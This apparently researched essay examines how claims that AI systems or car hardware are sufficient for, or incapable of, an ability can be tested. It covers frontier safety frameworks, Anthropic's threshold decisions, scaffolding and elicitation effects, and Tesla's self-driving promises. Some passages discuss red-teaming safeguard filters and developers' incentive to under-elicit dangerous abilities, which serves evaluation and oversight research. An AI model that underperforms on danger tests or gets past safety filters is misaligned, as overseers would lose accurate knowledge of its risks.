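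### How companies and the EU treat later gains

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

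Stelling and colleagues argue that danger thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. They also argue that companies may need stronger safeguards when scaffolding improves, even if the model stays the same. A safety margin makes sense only if a company has said how much risk it will accept. Every company scored below 25% on specifying this, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores reflect what companies put in writing, and some may do more in practice.

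The law gives these documents some force. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, under which they submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety chapter, from July 2025, calls for an "appropriate" safety margin to cover abilities that tests missed or that a model may gain after its assessment. It gives no number for this margin, so companies face the same difficulty that led Anthropic to abandon its buffer.

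Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. The 2025 version required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold without "surprising advances" in widely accessible methods of improving it. These included methods that a moderately well-funded group could use, but not those that needed confidential information or a lot of specially built infrastructure. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version in February, and the July revision was still current on December 2. The new policy contains less detail about specific tests. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold. For the most dangerous biological and chemical abilities, that argument should cover attackers who steal a model and modify it.

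The new approach can adapt to methods that nobody foresaw when Anthropic wrote the policy. It also makes the company harder to hold to account. Anthropic presents the strictest requirements as recommendations for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them on its own.

### Anthropic's decision to count future models

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal AI progress in a single year, and AI's own contribution could plausibly explain much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in effective compute, a year at double the rate equals about an 81-fold increase.

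On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

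Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements arrive late, and test scores show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that the question is hard to settle even afterwards. METR calculated that the unpublished figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

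An inability argument should include expected gains in its margin, and Anthropic's decision treats them in much the same way. This lets safeguards begin before a model has the ability, but outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic did not disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it was not free to share. A company that can use private forecasts to declare a threshold met could also use them to declare that it is still far away.

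### Relying on safeguards instead

A developer that can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability can argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it. Anthropic made this its default in 2025. Unless it could show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It expected that there might be long periods when it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule out the danger. In May of that year it applied the rule to Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them.

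This approach requires the developer to take precautions, which can be expensive, before knowing whether they are needed. Anthropic expected its stronger security standard to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees. It also has to run filters that block dangerous requests, monitor use, pay people who find ways around the filters, and arrange exemptions for trusted users whose legitimate work the filters would block. If the safeguards weren't ready and no temporary measure was adequate, the 2025 policy called for withdrawing the model from use or deleting its weights, depending on which protection was missing. Some of this spending will prove unnecessary because some of the models never had the ability.

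Competition adds to the problem. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might end up less safe. The concern is real, but the argument also suits a company that would rather not pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure their risks against those of competitors, standards can slip across the whole group.

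Developers who rely on safeguards still have to prove a negative, as they would if they claimed that the model lacked an ability. They have to show that every attack within some budget will fail. The practical advantage is that they can often see attacks on a hosted model and fix the weaknesses those attacks reveal. They can also compare their own attacks with those of outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a project in October 2026 to build an internal method of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in its public reward programme.

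A safety case can still depend on a model lacking an ability after safeguards are added. Anthropic's stronger security standard of 2025 was meant to stop weaker attackers and did not cover government hackers who targeted the company specifically. For those hackers, the case relied on the model adding little to what they could already do, which Anthropic expected further testing to confirm.

Developers of open-weight models mostly can't rely on safeguards instead, because users can remove them. If these developers can't show that a model lacks an ability, they can try to remove the ability, as Moonshot partly did, or keep the weights private.

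## How to test a claim before relying on it

People who buy a car for its promised software, or publish a model's weights because the model seems harmless, have to act before anyone knows whether the claim is true. They can still insist on a claim that later events could disprove, and check how good the evidence for it is.

### A form to fill in beforehand

The definition of sufficiency already lists most of what a claimant should write down. After naming the exact system, the claimant states:

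- the ability, and who or what decides whether an attempt succeeded
- the reliability, such as a success rate or an accident rate
- the conditions, including what the software around a model does
- the permitted changes and their budget, including which parts nobody may replace
- a date

A sufficiency claim should give a date by which the ability will be shown. Otherwise, the claimant can describe every failure as a delay. New methods keep appearing, so the date in an inability claim marks when readers should stop relying on it.

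A claim may need to give a model's version as well as its name. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, mention that the UK's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The later version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, so a claim based on the earlier version could have been out of date within weeks.

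The conditions should include which steps the scaffolding performs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the scaffolding handles every critical step and the model only fills in templates. Strong and weak models then get similar scores, and their scores differ only when the model has to do everything itself.

Claimants may revise the form later, but the original should stay public so that readers can see what changed.

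### What each kind of evidence can settle

A working demonstration is the strongest evidence that an existing system is sufficient for a capability, but observers still have to check which parts of the system produced the result. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolding for the small model GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the scaffolding did simple jobs, such as checking the format of answers, but a minority included ordinary programs that computed answers themselves. Success with such a scaffold shows that the model and scaffold together are sufficient, but not that the model's weights would be enough with a different scaffold.

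A resource limit can refute the claim that an existing system is sufficient for a later ability, but only if the ability needs that resource. Suppose a car's camera is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees. At a distance of 200 metres, each pixel covers about 15 centimetres of the scene, so no software can recognise the shape of a 10-centimetre object from a single image. This would rule out driverless operation only if the car had to recognise such small objects from that far away, and a car that can stop within 100 metres probably doesn't need to.

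Often neither kind of evidence is available when someone has to decide. The next best evidence is the claimant's record of predictions. Suppose a claimant is either a good forecaster, who is right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that the claimant is good by 1.8 (0.9 ÷ 0.5), and each wrong one divides them by 5 (0.5 ÷ 0.1), so about three correct forecasts make up for one wrong one. The forecasts count only if they are about things that could easily have gone the other way and the claimant recorded them before the result was known, as Qu recommends for measurements of a base model.

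Extrapolating a trend is weaker evidence, because it supports a claim only as far as the trend has held, and even the past trend may be uncertain. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with new tasks and test software. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the estimates for older models went down. Over two years, time horizons would grow 21-fold at the old rate and 48-fold at the new one. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

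The trend in time horizons reflects both better weights and better ways of using them, so it is weak evidence of what a single existing model will be able to do. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate a separate trend for improvements made after training. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that forecasting these gains would require new experiments, especially on how well different improvements combine.

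### Old and new weights with old and new methods

One such experiment would test an old and a new model, each with old and new methods. The numbers below are invented.

| | Methods of 2024 | Methods of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 2024 | 20% | 35% |
| Weights of 2026 | 40% | 70% |

Suppose that in 2024 a developer measured 20% and claimed that nobody could get the model above 30%. The old weights reach 35% with the new methods, so the claim was wrong if its budget covered those methods. Someone who saw only the 20% and the 70% could not have known that, because the new weights might have accounted for the whole rise.

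The new methods add 15 points to the old model's score but 30 to the new model's, because the new model makes better use of them. How much of the 50-point rise came from methods therefore depends on which model is used to measure their effect. The 15-point figure is the relevant one for judging the 2024 claim, because the old model lacks the new one's improvements.

The comparison needs many tasks. If each combination were tested on its own 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two gains (30 minus 15) would run from about −3 to 33 points, so the difference might be due to chance. Giving every combination the same tasks and repeating each run would narrow the interval. *MedicalHarness* (2026) describes how to split the variation in scores into the effects of the model, the scaffolding, how well the two suit each other, and chance differences between runs.

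*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) made a similar comparison between hardware and software, using programs that solve logic problems. It ran programs from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer, and programs from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer. Software progress had at least as much effect as hardware progress.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives three of the four scores needed to separate the effect of better tools from that of a better model on a programming test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 49.0% with a version that had more tools. The later Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2% with the extra tools, but its score with the original scaffold is missing. On these figures, better tools added about 15 points to the old model, and the new model added another 24. However, Anthropic released two sets of weights as Claude 3.5 Sonnet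 in 2024. If the first two scores came from different sets, some of the 15 points should be credited to the difference in weights.

In a more controlled test, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same scaffold and much larger inference budgets than usual. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each problem, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

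| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

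On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones, so a small budget can hide much of the difference between generations. This resembles the invented example, in which the new model gains more from new methods, though the test used only 12 problems.

The effect of scaffolding also varies greatly from test to test. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own Claude Code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tried three scaffolds with each of five models on a test for AI assistants. The choice of scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points, according to a summary in *Mingbird* (2026). But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three open-weight models under three scaffolds and found that the main difference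 was in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

A new method may even work worse than a simple one on a new model. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested an elaborate prompt that had helped an earlier model. GPT-5 scored 94.0% with it, the same as with no special prompt, and 96.4% with a simple request to reason step by step.

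These results make it risky to rely on a single new method. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that changing the scaffold affected how models approached a task and which tasks they solved, and concluded that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing each model with several scaffolds if the aim is to learn about the model itself.

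None of these language model studies changed the weights, although further training is often the most powerful method. A better way to test old claims that a model can't do something would be to apply today's reinforcement learning to an open-weight model from 2024. Moonshot came close with Kimi K3.1 Pro when it retrained the base of an earlier model, but it removed the cyberattack material at the same time.

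### Two claims on the form

The table shows the form filled in for a car computer and for a released model. The entries are examples of what a buyer or regulator might ask for, and neither Tesla nor any AI developer has committed to them.

| | Tesla's AI4 is enough for driverless use | An open-weight model can't carry out a network attack |
|---|---|---|
| System | The computer and cameras in cars already sold | The exact weights released |
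| Ability | Complete trips with nobody watching the road | Complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack without human help |
| Reliability | At most one death per 80 million miles | Success in under 1% of attempts |
| Conditions | Public roads across the United States, whenever a careful person would drive | Several networks chosen by outside testers |
| Permitted changes | Software updates and a stated amount of remote help | Any scaffolding, 100 million tokens per attempt and $1 million of further training |
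| Date | Shown by June 30, 2027 | True until the end of 2028 |

The car's deadline comes from Tesla's own forecast. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year". In December, WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reported that customers with AI4 still had to supervise their cars, even with version 15 of the software.

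Tesla would need about 240 million driverless miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that the death rate was below one per 80 million miles. Ten thousand cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in about six months, but few regulators would allow that many on the road without good reason to trust them. More common events, such as injuries, would provide evidence sooner. To judge these, outsiders would need the crash descriptions that Tesla withholds, the number of miles driven with no employee in the car, and how often remote staff stepped in. Tesla could also publish how much of AI4's measured memory bandwidth version 15 uses, which would show how much room is left for larger networks.

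The attack in the other column is modelled on The Last Ones, a simulation used by the UK institute. The institute ran five models on it five times each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Five attempts are enough to compare models but far too few to show that a model can't complete the simulation. If a model fails all five, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, or 30 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that would cost $60,000, which a large developer can easily afford.

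Testers also need to know whether a larger budget would help. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

If a model completes 40% of the steps with 50 million tokens and 42% with 100 million, it gains 2 points per doubling, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase (2 / log₁₀ 2). McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point per tenfold increase as levelling off. Three of the five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, so their failures to finish are little evidence of what they could do with a larger budget. Even a flat curve wouldn't show what a model could do after further training, so the developer should also train the model on correct solutions to similar attacks, test it on networks it hasn't seen, and add a safety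 margin for later methods.

### How far a claimant's interest should count

A claimant's interest matters a great deal when their word is the only evidence, but very little if anyone can repeat the test. Suppose a company that takes payment in advance would call its hardware sufficient 95% of the time if it were sufficient and 80% of the time if it weren't. A buyer who starts out 50% sure that the hardware is sufficient should be only 54% sure after hearing the claim, but should drop to 20% if the company instead admits that the hardware is not enough. These percentages are invented, but they show why Musk's admission about Hardware 3 deserves more weight than his assurance about AI4. Electrek suspects that the assurance was meant to stop buyers from waiting for the next chip.

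AI developers want high scores on the tests they advertise and low scores on tests of danger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that companies' scores for their own models are consistently 2 to 4 points higher than the best results from open-source scaffolds, and attributes the difference to the companies' better scaffolding. A simple safeguard would be to require developers to put at least as much effort into eliciting dangerous abilities as into the results they advertise. A developer can also benefit from warning that its own model is "too dangerous to release", because the warning can be a boast about the model's abilities.

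Campaigners who warn of danger may attract more attention and money with an alarming claim, and they can easily leave out how much expert help a demonstration needed. Filling in the budget would show how much it needed. But if the demonstration works within the stated budget, it refutes the developer's claim that the system lacks the ability, no matter who ran it.

Sceptics' reputations can suffer if a system succeeds, so they may be tempted to redefine the ability afterwards. They can also avoid the risk by predicting nothing. Electrek doubted Hardware 3 for years and could fairly write in April 2026 that "we were right". On AI4, it concluded "we'll see". That is reasonable given the evidence, but it can't turn out to be wrong, so Electrek should get no credit for it later.

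### Making a wrong claim costly

Refunds are the most direct remedy for buyers, but those who have to fight for them individually may get little. Benzinga reports that a Tesla owner named Dobin waited almost a year for an arbitration hearing and won back $10,600, the price of Full Self-Driving plus tax. He won because Tesla had not disclosed that drivers needed a certain safety score to unlock the software, so the decision did not settle whether the hardware was sufficient. For now, buyers in California also have to sue individually over the hardware claim. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 owners of Hardware 3 cars bought the package. One $10,600 refund would not make Tesla more careful, but having to refund all of those owners might have. If they paid $8,000 each on average, that would cost $2.4 billion.

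A duty to replace inadequate parts has a mixed record. Electrek's *Tesla was forced to reimburse Full Self-Driving in arbitration* notes that Tesla replaced older computers with Hardware 3. That replacement turned out to be inadequate too. On the October earnings call, Tesla skipped a highly ranked shareholder question about free upgrades for Hardware 3 owners, and by December it was offering them a discount instead. More than 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined an initiative preparing legal action. Replacement helps only if an adequate part exists, so buyers should also be entitled to a refund if the company can't show by the deadline that the new part works.

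Regulators can act faster when they threaten sales. In December 2025 a California administrative judge ruled on allegations that Tesla had exaggerated what its driver assistance could do, and the state was ready to suspend the company's sales licence for 30 days. By mid-February Tesla had dropped the Autopilot name in California and made clearer when Full Self-Driving needs supervision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). The threat led Tesla to change its advertising, but it did not help people who had already paid.

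None of this would help much with a false claim that a model is harmless, because the victims of a cyberattack are usually not the developer's customers. Outside testers would help more, since they can find the mistake before release. They need permission to train the model, enough computing power to continue until results level off, and the right to publish what they find, which METR had only in part when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. They should also test the version that the developer releases.

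Public forecasts take little effort and can test both kinds of claim. Between Musk's guess in April 2026 and Elluswamy's forecast in October, the date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars slipped by about six months. Anyone can see the delay because Tesla named a date, but so far it has lost only some credibility as a result. If a company had to keep advance payments in a separate account and return them when it missed its deadline, it would have a reason to choose the date carefully, and buyers would not need to go to court.
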